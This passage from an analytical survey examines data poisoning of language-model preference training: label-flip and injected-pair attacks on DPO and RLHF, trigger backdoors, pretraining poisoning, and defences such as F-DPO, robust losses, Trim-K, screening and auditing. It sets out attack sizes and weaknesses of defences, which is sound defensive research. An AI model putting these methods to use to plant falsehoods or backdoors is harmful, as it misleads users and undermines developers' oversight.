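On a service with millions of users, honest ratings would far outnumber any that one attacker could supply, and they might dilute the attack. Hillel and colleagues tested this with false financial news, such as a claim that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9 per cent in a day. The model chose the false headlines 34 per cent of the time before tuning and 80.7 per cent of the time after KTO training on the standard mix. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73 per cent.

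They conclude that success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples. Similarly, they cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who report that the number of samples needed for poisoning stays nearly constant as datasets grow. They attribute this to poisoned examples all pushing the model the same way, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes it in unrelated directions and doesn't cancel the effect.

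However, the 73 per cent comes from forced choices between two given answers. In open answers about the same kind of news, far more poisoned examples made no difference. The result shows that diluting the poisoned ratings with clean ones doesn't protect a model's preference in such choices, but not that 100 ratings can make a model spread fake news.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical analysis, seems to contradict the idea that the share of false preferences doesn't matter. It considers an attacker who adds preference pairs to a clean dataset. It assumes a log-linear policy, in which training adjusts only the weights on each answer's fixed list of features, roughly like training only the last layer of a network. Moya and colleagues also used this kind of simplified model.

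For DPO, they prove that a certain number of added pairs is always enough, and this number grows in proportion to the clean dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, take this to mean that the attacker *needs* a number of pairs that grows with the dataset. That overstates the result, because an upper bound shows only what is sufficient. The lower bound, which says how many pairs the attacker needs at a minimum, is roughly

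n ≥ (λ/0.28) × (d − √ε)² − n_clean

Here d is the distance between the target model's weights and the reference model's, ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, and λ is the strength of an extra penalty on moving the weights. The bound falls as the clean dataset grows. With λ = 1, d = 5 and ε = 0, the attacker needs at least 90 pairs if there are no clean data. With 100 clean pairs, the bound is −10, which is uninformative. The bound is also uninformative when λ is zero, as in the ordinary DPO loss.

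The attackers in the two results also have different goals. Nika and colleagues' attacker wants the model's answers to all prompts to stay close to a chosen target. The attacker in the feedback experiment wants to change the answers to a few questions and doesn't care about the rest.

With a log-linear policy, training stops when the gradients from all the preference pairs and the penalty sum to zero. If the features are scaled so that no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, each added pair contributes a gradient of length at most 2β. To make training stop at the target model, an attacker therefore needs to add at least F/(2β) pairs, where F is the length of the combined gradient from the clean pairs and the penalty at the target.

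If the clean data contain nothing related to the planted claim, moving the weights towards the claim doesn't change the margin on any clean pair, so the clean pairs don't oppose the move. Only the penalty does, and it is the same whether there are a thousand clean pairs or a million. But if one clean pair in a hundred has a question about Australia's capital with Canberra as the preferred answer, the opposition grows with the dataset, and so does the number of false pairs needed to overcome it.

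On this account, the absolute number of false pairs matters for claims that ordinary data don't mention, and their share matters for claims that ordinary data contradict. An invented animal clearly belongs to the first group, and a made-up market crash probably mostly does too, since general chat feedback is unlikely to contain much about it. The dilution experiment therefore provides little evidence about well-known facts that users often ask about and rate correctly. A useful test would plant the same falsehood in datasets of the same size but with different numbers of pairs that contradict it.

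### What one flipped label does

An annotator can change which answer in a pair is marked as chosen but can't add pairs. Yang and colleagues show that for a log-linear policy, each label flip changes the DPO gradient by a fixed amount, which makes the effect of many flips much easier to predict.

Let θ be the model's weights, θ_ref the reference model's, and Δ the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The sum over all possible answers cancels when one probability is divided by the other, so

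β × margin = β(θ − θ_ref) · Δ

Call this quantity u. With the original label, the pair's loss is −log σ(u) and its gradient is

−β σ(−u) Δ

With the label flipped, the loss is −log σ(−u) and the gradient is

+β σ(u) Δ

The flip therefore changes the gradient by

β [σ(u) + σ(−u)] Δ = βΔ

because σ(u) and σ(−u) always add up to 1. The result doesn't contain θ, so the change is the same at every stage of training. At the start, when u = 0, the original label pushes towards its chosen answer with a weight of 0.5 and the flipped label pushes the other way with 0.5. If training has already raised u to 2, the original label would push with only 0.12, but the flipped one pushes back with 0.88. The total difference is 1 in both cases.

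In a real network, the features change during training, so Δ becomes the gradient of the margin, which depends on the network's current parameters. The weights 0.12 and 0.88 still add up to 1, but the direction of the change is no longer fixed. The result is exact for the simplified model and at best an approximation for a fully trained network.

In the simplified model, each flipped label contributes a fixed vector. The attacker knows how strongly the clean data would pull the model away from the target and needs flips whose vectors add up to cancel that pull. Each flip contributes at most 2β, so at β = 0.1, cancelling a pull of strength 1 takes at least five flips. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, and sometimes no set works. Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which a given number of flips can't succeed, for example because the available vectors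 are too weak.

This agrees with the practical limit on annotators, who can reverse the preference in an existing pair by flipping its label but can't add a new comparison that way. If none of the pairs contrasts Sydney with Canberra, their vectors may not combine into a change that affects this fact and little else.

Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on synthetic data and on small samples of a public preference dataset. In one test, they picked seven flips among 50 pairs and computed the target model those flips would produce. Both methods then found exactly those seven flips. The test shows that the methods can recover a solution known to exist, but not how often one would exist for a target an attacker chose freely.

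Kusaka and colleagues studied how an annotator could get the same effect with fewer flipped labels. They start from a reward model with fixed features. The labels affect this model only through one sum of feature differences per feature. If there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of labels give the same sums and therefore the same model, so the annotator can replace one set of flips with a smaller set that has the same effect. In synthetic data, this reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

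They then trained three full language models with DPO, although the theory assumes fixed features. The original attack flipped 5 per cent of the labels to make answers longer. Their method reduced the number of flips by 8 to 13 per cent on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, and by 20 to 30 per cent on one of about 161,000, where a 30 per cent reduction means about 5,600 flips instead of about 8,000. With fewer than 4,000 pairs, it did not reduce the number of flips.

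The reduced set of flips also had a weaker effect in some cases. For the smallest model on the larger dataset, it made answers 27 per cent longer, compared with 55 per cent for the original set, so part of the reduction in flips there came from accepting about half the effect.

These results are weak evidence of how many flips it would take to teach a false fact. Every answer has a length, so almost any pair can help teach a preference about length, while only pairs about Australia's capital can directly teach the claim that it is Sydney. A single fact might therefore take fewer flips, if suitable pairs exist. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Kusaka and colleagues tested a single false fact.

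### Is DPO easier to poison than reinforcement learning?

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues were among the first to study poisoning in DPO. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give harmful answers when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. To poison a pair, they added the trigger to the prompt and flipped the label, so that the harmful answer became the chosen one.

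They compared flipping random pairs with flipping the pairs on which a model trained on clean data had the largest margins. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers were after five passes through the data.

| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
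| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Selected pairs at 0.5 per cent (roughly 212 pairs) had about the same effect as random pairs at 4 per cent. The results for random pairs are noisy, since 5 per cent did less damage than 4 per cent.

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable than RLHF with PPO, which needed at least 4 per cent of the data to be poisoned in earlier work by Rando and Tramèr. But DPO also needed about 4 to 5 per cent when pairs were flipped at random, so the two methods look similar unless the attacker chooses the pairs. Choosing them made DPO easier to poison but reportedly hadn't helped against PPO. The comparison is also indirect, because Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO results from the earlier paper rather than repeating the experiment.

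To select the most influential pairs, an attacker needs the clean dataset and a model trained on it. Those pairs differed from one model to another. An annotator who sees one pair at a time couldn't select them this way.

Without a trigger, poisoning was much harder. Selected pairs had to make up about 25 per cent of the data to match the effect of random pairs at 50 per cent. This fits the account of when share matters, because the remaining clean pairs directly train the model against a general tendency to give harmful answers, but not against one that depends on a trigger they don't contain. A planted fact has no trigger phrase, but the question may act as one. If few clean pairs mention wags, little of the training data counters a false answer to a question containing the word "wag".

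The model was also easier to poison at lower values of β. A lower β lets the model move further from the reference model. It also weakens the pull from both the flipped and the clean pairs, so this finding need not conflict with Yang and colleagues' result that cancelling a fixed pull takes more flips when β is lower.

Nika and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the two training methods. According to their theory, the further the target model is from the reference model, the more preference pairs an attack on DPO needs relative to one on RLHF. That would make DPO harder to turn towards a very different model, even if it is easier to poison with a narrow backdoor.

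However, the comparison depends heavily on the extra penalty λ, which is the same for the reward model's weights in RLHF and the change in the language model's weights in DPO. If both use the same features, the reward weights needed to reach a given target are only β times as large as the change needed in the language model's weights. The penalty grows with the square of the weights, so it is 1/β² times as large for DPO, or 100 times at β = 0.1. With no clean data and no tolerated error, the two bounds differ by exactly this factor, however far away the target is. Some of DPO's apparent robustness therefore comes from how the analysis scales the penalty.

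Neither comparison shows whether DPO or PPO makes it easier to plant a false fact. Testing this would require using the same false preference pairs for both methods, tuning each method properly, and grading open-ended answers to the plain question.

### Falsehoods that arrive before preference training

Someone who publishes false text on the web doesn't need access to the preference data if the falsehood can survive preference training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this by pretraining models of five sizes, from about 600 million to seven billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text, about 100 million tokens, then trained the models on clean data with SFT and DPO.

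One of their four attacks aimed to change the model's beliefs. The researchers chose 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Nile or the Yangtze is longer, and 50 comparisons between products. They wrote dialogues in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favours the same side, which is the wrong one in the factual cases. Each comparison had 50 versions of the question, 40 for training and 10 for testing.

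After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for facts as well as products. One sample answer from the seven-billion-parameter model contained the false claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, along with invented areas for both states.

Zhang and colleagues measured success by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers, one for each side. As with Hillel and colleagues' forced choices, a model can pass this test without giving the false answer when it writes freely. The sample about Texas shows that the model sometimes gave the false answer in free writing, but not how often.

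The DPO data also probably contained few pairs that would correct these falsehoods, such as pairs about the lengths of rivers or the sizes of American states, because the data were meant to make the model more helpful and safer. A different attack in the same study, which taught models to answer harmful requests after a trigger phrase, did not measurably survive. Safety training countered that behaviour much more directly. The models may also have been too weak to learn it well, since their answers to triggered prompts often turned into nonsense.

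Poisoning 0.1 per cent of a pretraining dataset may be feasible. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia makes up 4.3 per cent of the dataset Zhang and colleagues used, so an attacker could poison about 0.27 per cent of it through Wikipedia alone. An attack that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase survived with only 0.001 per cent of the data poisoned, but the researchers did not test false beliefs at that level.

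They also didn't vary the preference data about the planted claims. Adding pairs that favour the true answers would show whether DPO can correct a falsehood learned in pretraining, and how many pairs that takes.

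## Checking preference data and training with corrupted labels

Honest raters can also produce preference labels that favor false answers. An annotator who compares "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" with the bare answer "Canberra" may choose Sydney because that answer is fuller and sounds more confident. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* to argue that ordinary preference data can accidentally teach models falsehoods.

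*ROPO* (2024) cites studies in which 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels were wrong or ambiguous, whether people or language models supplied them. *RE-PO* attributes such errors to causes including mistakes, inconsistent instructions and deliberate sabotage. Many preference labels concern taste or usefulness, so the share that rewards a false statement is probably smaller.

### Correcting labels with F-DPO

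In January 2026 Chaduvula and colleagues introduced factuality-aware DPO, or F-DPO, which changes both the labels and the loss. A judge model first gives each answer a value h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a false or invented claim. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps their labels. It then calculates Δh, the rejected answer's h minus the chosen answer's. After the swaps, Δh is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 if the two answers have the same value. The loss is

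loss = −log σ(β × (margin − λ × Δh))

where λ sets how much extra weight factual differences get. When Δh is 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

The recommended λ of 100 is so large that the push towards the factual answer stays nearly constant throughout training. At β = 0.1, the factor that scales each training step starts at almost 1 instead of 0.5, and falls to 0.5 only when the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of e^100. Training without the usual weighting can make a model's output degenerate, but helpfulness scores on Chaduvula and colleagues' own test set rose for all seven models.

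The researchers started with about 80,000 pairs from a public dataset and had GPT-4o-mini label the answers. They had a language model write extra false answers by adding two or three errors to correct ones. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs, and in 20,000 of them only the chosen answer was factual. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

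| Model | Before preference training | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on every model, but it still left Gemma-2-2B less factual than before training. Swapping labels without the extra margin helped all five models the researchers tried it on. The rate fell from 8.0 to 3.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent on Qwen3-8B. Because the researchers balanced the mix of pairs, the results for ordinary DPO don't show how much damage a typical dataset would do.

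### How much depends on the fact-checker

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could score well by learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. GPT-4o-mini's grades correlated with human grades at 0.8 on a sample, but they didn't measure only truth. It gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that went along with a request to break an agency's encryption and 9 to a refusal, and its reasons were partly ethical.

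TruthfulQA provides better evidence because it has its own reference answers. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the version with one correct option rose from 50.0 to 58.5 per cent with F-DPO and fell to 47.2 with ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts that GPT-4o-mini also graded, the gains mostly disappeared. Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the main test, gave about 24 answers with low factuality scores, up from about 14.

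Under the labelling instructions, the judge also had to mark an answer as false if it was vague, incomplete or impossible to verify. If a pair of answers is about something obscure, such as the invented "wag" in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the judge can't verify either one, so it should mark both as false. Δh is then 0, and F-DPO trains the model on the planted claim just as ordinary DPO would.

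A developer could drop every pair in which both answers fail the check. When Chaduvula and colleagues did this, they lost 10,000 pairs. The share of low-scoring answers rose from 0.8 to 2.4 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B but fell from 8.2 to 6.2 per cent on Qwen2-7B. This tradeoff seems reasonable because it removes claims that nobody can check.

A judge that is confidently wrong is more dangerous. If it marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, F-DPO will swap the preferred and rejected answers in pairs that were labelled correctly, then train the model to answer "Sydney" more strongly than ordinary DPO would.

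### Checks from collection to testing

A fact-checker is only one of the checks a developer can use. The case for the others rests mainly on reasoning about how false preferences spread.

The first check is to record who wrote each prompt, who or what wrote the answers, and who labelled them. If one pair turns out to be false, the developer can find all the other data from the same source. The record can't reveal that a pair is false, and it helps less if an attacker uses many accounts or takes over a trusted one. It also does little about a misconception that many honest raters share.

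The developer can also limit how many pairs any one source contributes. With a cap of 50 pairs per account, someone who wants to insert 250 needs five accounts. A fixed cap is safer than a percentage, because the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share when the rest of the data doesn't mention the claim. A cap of 0.1 per cent allows 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 but 1,000 in a dataset of a million. Caps fail against coordinated accounts, and they can exclude good data if one specialist firm supplies most of the reliable medical pairs, for example.

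The next step is to fact-check the chosen answer against the rejected one, because a falsehood in the rejected answer is usually harmless. The checker needs access to sources, since the judge in *Style-Debiased DPO* detected far more factual differences when it had the original article and stricter scoring. Harm filters can't replace this check, as those used by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues passed nearly all of their false data. Even with sources, a checker will miss claims that are too recent or obscure for those sources to cover, such as a false report about a small company's latest product. Fact-checking also can't catch every kind of damage. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that harmless-looking preference pairs can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

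Searching for clusters of pairs that teach the same claim can help when nobody can verify the claim. The developer groups pairs by the claim that separates the chosen answer from the rejected one, then looks for claims that suddenly appear in many pairs and are always chosen or always rejected. A few hundred pairs about an unknown animal would stand out, but so would a few hundred about a newly elected prime minister, so a person has to decide which clusters are suspicious. The search would miss a falsehood that takes only a few pairs to teach, or one whose wording varies so much that the software doesn't group the pairs together. It could also overlook false pairs on a subject that already attracts a lot of feedback.

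Finally, the developer can hold back a set of factual questions and compare the model's open-ended answers before and after training. A general test will miss any claim it doesn't cover, as it did in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, so some of the questions should come from the clusters in the training data, including clusters that passed review. The developer may not know the right answer when a claim is new or obscure, but a change from "I don't know" to a confident statement would still be a reason to investigate.

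### An illustrative screening calculation

In an invented example, a dataset of 100,000 pairs includes 250 that promote the same false claim. A judge catches 90 per cent of these poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Sound pairs | 1,995 | 97,755 | 99,750 |
| All pairs | 2,220 | 97,780 | 100,000 |

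Although the judge is fairly accurate, only about 10 per cent of the pairs it flags are poisoned, because the data contains far more sound pairs than poisoned ones. Reviewing all the flagged pairs would take one person 111 hours at three minutes each. Deleting them would be quicker and would remove 2 per cent of the sound data.

Swapping the labels of all flagged pairs, as F-DPO does with pairs judged to be the wrong way round, would be a mistake here because it would correct 225 labels but corrupt 1,995, leaving the dataset with 2,020 wrong labels instead of 250. The new errors would be spread across many subjects, so they might do less harm to any one fact. But with this judge, swapping reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than about 2.2 per cent were wrong to begin with, so it is better suited to common accidental errors than to rare deliberate ones.

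The estimate that 25 poisoned pairs remain in the data is also misleading, because the judge's 90 per cent success rate is an average over many claims and these 250 pairs all make the same one. The judge may catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them, depending on whether it can tell that the claim is false. In the extreme case, there is a 90 per cent chance that no poisoned pairs remain and a 10 per cent chance that all 250 do.

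### Losses that allow for random errors

Because some wrong labels will get through, researchers have also modified the DPO loss to tolerate them. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong and adds some of the loss for the opposite label:

loss = −(1 − ε) × log σ(β × margin) − ε × log σ(−β × margin)

As Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, explain, this loss makes the model settle at a fixed distance from the reference model. It is lowest when

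margin = (1/β) × log((1 − ε)/ε)

Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point when all the labels agree. Whether the stopping point protects a fact depends on β and ε. In the Australian example, the two cities become equally likely at a margin of 2.89. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, conservative DPO would continue past that to a margin of 22. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović trained a small model with β = 0.6 and ε = 0.25. With those settings, training would stop at a margin of 1.83, and Canberra would remain 2.9 times as likely as Sydney. The same limit would also restrict training on a pair that corrects a real error.

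Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that conservative DPO is biased. If labels flip at random, its average loss differs from the loss on clean labels. Their alternative, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded label) − ε × L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L is the ordinary DPO loss. To see why this removes the bias, let A be the loss for the true label and B the loss for the false one. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − ε, and the top line is then (1 − ε)A − εB. It is false with probability ε, and the top line is then (1 − ε)B − εA. In the average, the B terms cancel and what remains is

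[(1 − ε)² − ε²] × A / (1 − 2ε) = A

so the average loss is the same as on clean data.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for the simplified log-linear policy, the gap between the trained model's reward and the best possible reward shrinks as the dataset grows. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies their bound on this gap by 1/(1 − 2ε). With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the factor is 2.5, so the developer needs about six times as many pairs for the same guarantee. They also report that rDPO was more robust than ordinary and conservative DPO when they added random noise to data on film reviews and on helpful and harmless answers.

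### When every wrong label supports the same claim

The proof for rDPO assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the pair is about, and that this chance is below one half. Deliberate poisoning breaks the assumption of a uniform error rate. In the screening example, the error rate is 0.25 per cent across the dataset but may be 100 per cent among pairs about the planted claim. A developer who sets ε to the correct overall rate gets almost no protection. At β = 0.1, conservative DPO would keep increasing the margin until it reached about 60, and rDPO would barely differ from ordinary DPO.

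Setting ε higher makes rDPO worse. Conservative DPO subtracts ε from ordinary DPO's weighting factor, which starts at 0.5, while rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.3, the starting weight is 0.2 for conservative DPO and 1.25 for rDPO.

rDPO can push so hard because it expects correct labels to oppose the wrong ones. If 30 per cent of labels flip at random, the opposing pushes leave exactly the net effect of DPO on clean data. But if every pair on the subject favours Sydney, nothing pushes back. The model initially moves towards Sydney 2.5 times as strongly as with ordinary DPO, and the extra weight of 0.75 never fades.

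Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, also argue that the error rate varies between pairs, since some answers are harder to judge than others. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates the probability of error for each pair and can reverse the direction of the training update when that probability is above one half. It bases the estimate on the answers' length, how predictable they are to the model and the model's implicit rewards for them.

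None of these features directly measures truth. Xu and colleagues also use only the size of the difference between the two answers, so the features don't depend on which answer is marked chosen. They are therefore the same whether a pair agrees with the model's knowledge or contradicts it. A short, fluent pair about Sydney and Canberra would probably look easy to label.

### Limiting the effect of deliberate flips

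*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) presents a defence that doesn't assume random errors. It builds on the same researchers' earlier finding that, for a log-linear policy, flipping one label changes the DPO gradient by a fixed vector, whose length is the same whichever answer is marked chosen. A defender can therefore calculate how much damage a flip could do in each pair without knowing which labels are wrong.

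Their method Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest damage scores before training. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them less weight, with the least weight for the highest scores. The guarantee for Trim-K covers every possible set of up to K flips among N pairs. After trimming, the average gradient differs from the one on the full clean dataset by at most

(effect of removing sound pairs) + K × δ/(N − K)

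where δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. If training also stays within a bounded region, the final weights differ from those of clean training by at most this amount divided by μ. This last quantity measures how strongly the data resist a change in the direction where they resist it least.

The guarantee is weak for a single obscure fact because the limit on the change in weights is divided by μ. With 100,000 pairs, K = 250, β = 0.1 and the highest possible scores for all pairs, the limit on the gradient difference is 0.0015. If only 250 of the remaining pairs involve the planted claim, μ is at most 0.000025, so the limit on the change in weights is at least 60. The limit on the KL divergence between the two models' answers is half the square of that, or at least 1,800, which is so high that it rules out almost no difference between the answers.

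The scores may also miss the relevant pairs, because a pair gets a high score when its two answers have very different features. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are probably similar by this measure, so Trim-K would tend to keep that pair and remove good pairs whose answers differ more.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 pairs from a public dataset based on Reddit. They converted each answer into 384 features with a fixed text encoder and trained a linear model to choose among existing answers, rather than fine-tuning a full language model. They flipped the labels of 30 per cent of the pairs, which were either chosen at random, the highest-scoring, or selected to steer the model towards a particular target. The table shows the average KL divergence from a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. The penalty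 in two of the rows discourages the weights from moving away from the reference model. WDPO is an existing method for preferences that vary between groups or over time.

| Method | Random flips | Flips in highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO with ε = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
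| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, even though it had the correct error rate in both cases. The comparison didn't include conservative DPO. Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes, but only 42 per cent of the targeted flips were among those pairs, and against that attack it did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement there came from the penalty, with a smaller contribution from trimming. A test with a small neural network in place of the linear model gave the same pattern.

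The penalty moved the model 0.069 away from the clean result even when no labels were wrong. In a smaller experiment on three datasets with 5 per cent of labels flipped, every penalised method ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO. An attacker who wants to plant one obscure fact might need to flip far fewer than 5 per cent of labels, so this defence could easily do more harm than the attack.

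The defender also has to choose K, and the guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips. Yang and colleagues chose K by comparison with a model trained on clean data, which a real defender wouldn't have, and the value was still too low in 21 of 36 cases. The penalised methods beat ordinary DPO even with the wrong K, but 20 per cent of the labels in that experiment were flipped.

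The average KL divergence over thousands of prompts is also a poor way to detect a planted fact, because it could stay close to zero while the model's answers about one animal or company changed completely. The experiments didn't test whether any model had learned a particular false statement.

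## Detecting an edited model and repairing it

People who download a finished model or use one through a website usually can't see the preference pairs used to fine-tune it, so they have to look for planted falsehoods in the model itself. How well they can do that depends on whether they have only its answers, an earlier version to compare it with, or the weights.

### With only the answers

An auditor who already suspects a claim can ask about it in several formats. In the Australian example, they could make the model choose between Canberra and Sydney, ask it an open question about the capital, and have it plan a visit to the federal parliament.

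The formats can disagree in either direction. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, user ratings shifted the model's forced choices towards the planted claim, while its open answers mostly reverted to what it had stated before. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found the reverse when they continued pretraining several models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In three model families, some written answers gave the false capital even though the model assigned the true one a higher probability. No written answer gave the true capital when the false one had the higher probability.

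Tian and Rizoiu devised a practical task, a game called Guess the Capital, in which a fixed program has to find a country's capital among eight city cards. The program asks the trained model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities from the cards. It then picks the card that best fits the answers, so only the model's answers can change the outcome.

After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the planted capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons, but the program picked that city in only 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of games. Part of this gap arises because the game tolerates one wrong answer, so the planted city can win only if two or three answers favour it over the true one. The false training also caused other mistakes. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 88.1 to 61.7 per cent while picks of the planted city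 rose by only 10.3 percentage points, so an auditor who counted only those picks would miss more than half of the damage.

A correct direct answer doesn't prove that a model is safe either. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the right city to the planted one, and 12 of the 18 in which the next smallest did.

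The auditor also has to look for the claim, not just particular words. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The trained models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

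Challenging the answer mainly exposes shallow edits, since the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents usually maintained their false claims when challenged. The auditor should also challenge some true answers, because a model that changes every answer when challenged would otherwise look edited.

Comparing the answers with outside sources works however deeply the claim is embedded in the model. Other models can also help if they come from different developers and don't share an ancestor. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a good source, since they may have learned the same mistake from the web. Disagreement can be informative even about something obscure. If one model confidently describes an animal called a "wag" and five others can't identify it, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

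Rozner and colleagues used direct questions to test facts planted with KDPO, a close variant of DPO, and Hillel and colleagues did the same for one DPO run. KDPO's portability test also included related questions. Slocum and colleagues' challenges and Tian and Rizoiu's game did not involve facts planted with DPO.

### Asking the model what it was taught

Finding a falsehood is much harder when the auditor doesn't know what it is about. Slocum and colleagues told models trained on synthetic documents that someone had recently fine-tuned them on false information, and asked what it was. The models struggled to name the planted claim in a single reply. They did better when a second model that didn't know the subject questioned them over four turns.

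The models mentioned the planted claim about equally often whether the researchers described the information as true or false, so mentioning it did not necessarily mean they had identified it as false. Slocum and colleagues conclude that training on many documents about one subject had made that subject more likely to come up, even in unrelated conversations. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each document with a special marker almost removed the models' ability to identify the claim.

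Asking the model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs worked better, and often led it to name the planted claim. This may be an artefact of the training documents, which used many words for surprise and so probably taught the model to associate the claim with being surprising. Slocum and colleagues advise researchers who build models for auditing exercises to check for such shortcuts.

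They didn't try the question on models trained with DPO, and there is little reason to expect it to work there. A preference pair that contrasts "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with "The capital of Australia is Canberra" doesn't present either answer as surprising.

### With an earlier version of the model

Preference training can move a model most of the way towards a falsehood before its answer changes. An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can measure this movement with the same log-ratio that DPO uses. They need the probabilities that both versions assign to the answers being checked, but not the training data or β.

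The auditor first collects a bank of questions, each with a true answer and a plausible false one. For each question they calculate

shift = log(π(false)/π(true)) − log(π_ref(false)/π_ref(true))

where π is the current model and π_ref the earlier one. This is the DPO margin with the false answer in the place of the chosen one. A positive shift means that the false answer has gained ground. The auditor then ranks the questions by shift and investigates those at the top.

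The table illustrates this with invented probabilities.

| Capital of | True answer, before and after | False answer, before and after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra, 0.90 → 0.30 | Sydney, 0.05 → 0.60 | 3.58 |
| Turkey | Ankara, 0.95 → 0.85 | Istanbul, 0.03 → 0.13 | 1.58 |
| Canada | Ottawa, 0.96 → 0.95 | Toronto, 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Kazakhstan | Astana, 0.40 → 0.41 | Almaty, 0.55 → 0.54 | −0.04 |

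Australia correctly comes first. Turkey would pass an ordinary test, because Ankara is still 6.5 times as likely as Istanbul, but its shift suggests that something affected it. Perhaps training on Sydney also taught the model to favour large, famous cities. Kazakhstan would fail an ordinary test, but the comparison doesn't flag it because it only detects changes, and the model was already wrong before training.

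Like the DPO loss, the shift depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so it can't always distinguish a successful edit from a failed one. The failed edit that left Sydney at 0.04 and Canberra at 0.02 would also have a shift of 3.58. The auditor should therefore also check each answer's log-ratio separately. In the table, log(π/π_ref) is 2.48 for Sydney and −1.10 for Canberra. In the failed edit, it is −0.22 for Sydney and −3.81 for Canberra, which shows that the true answer became much less likely while the planted one did not become more likely.

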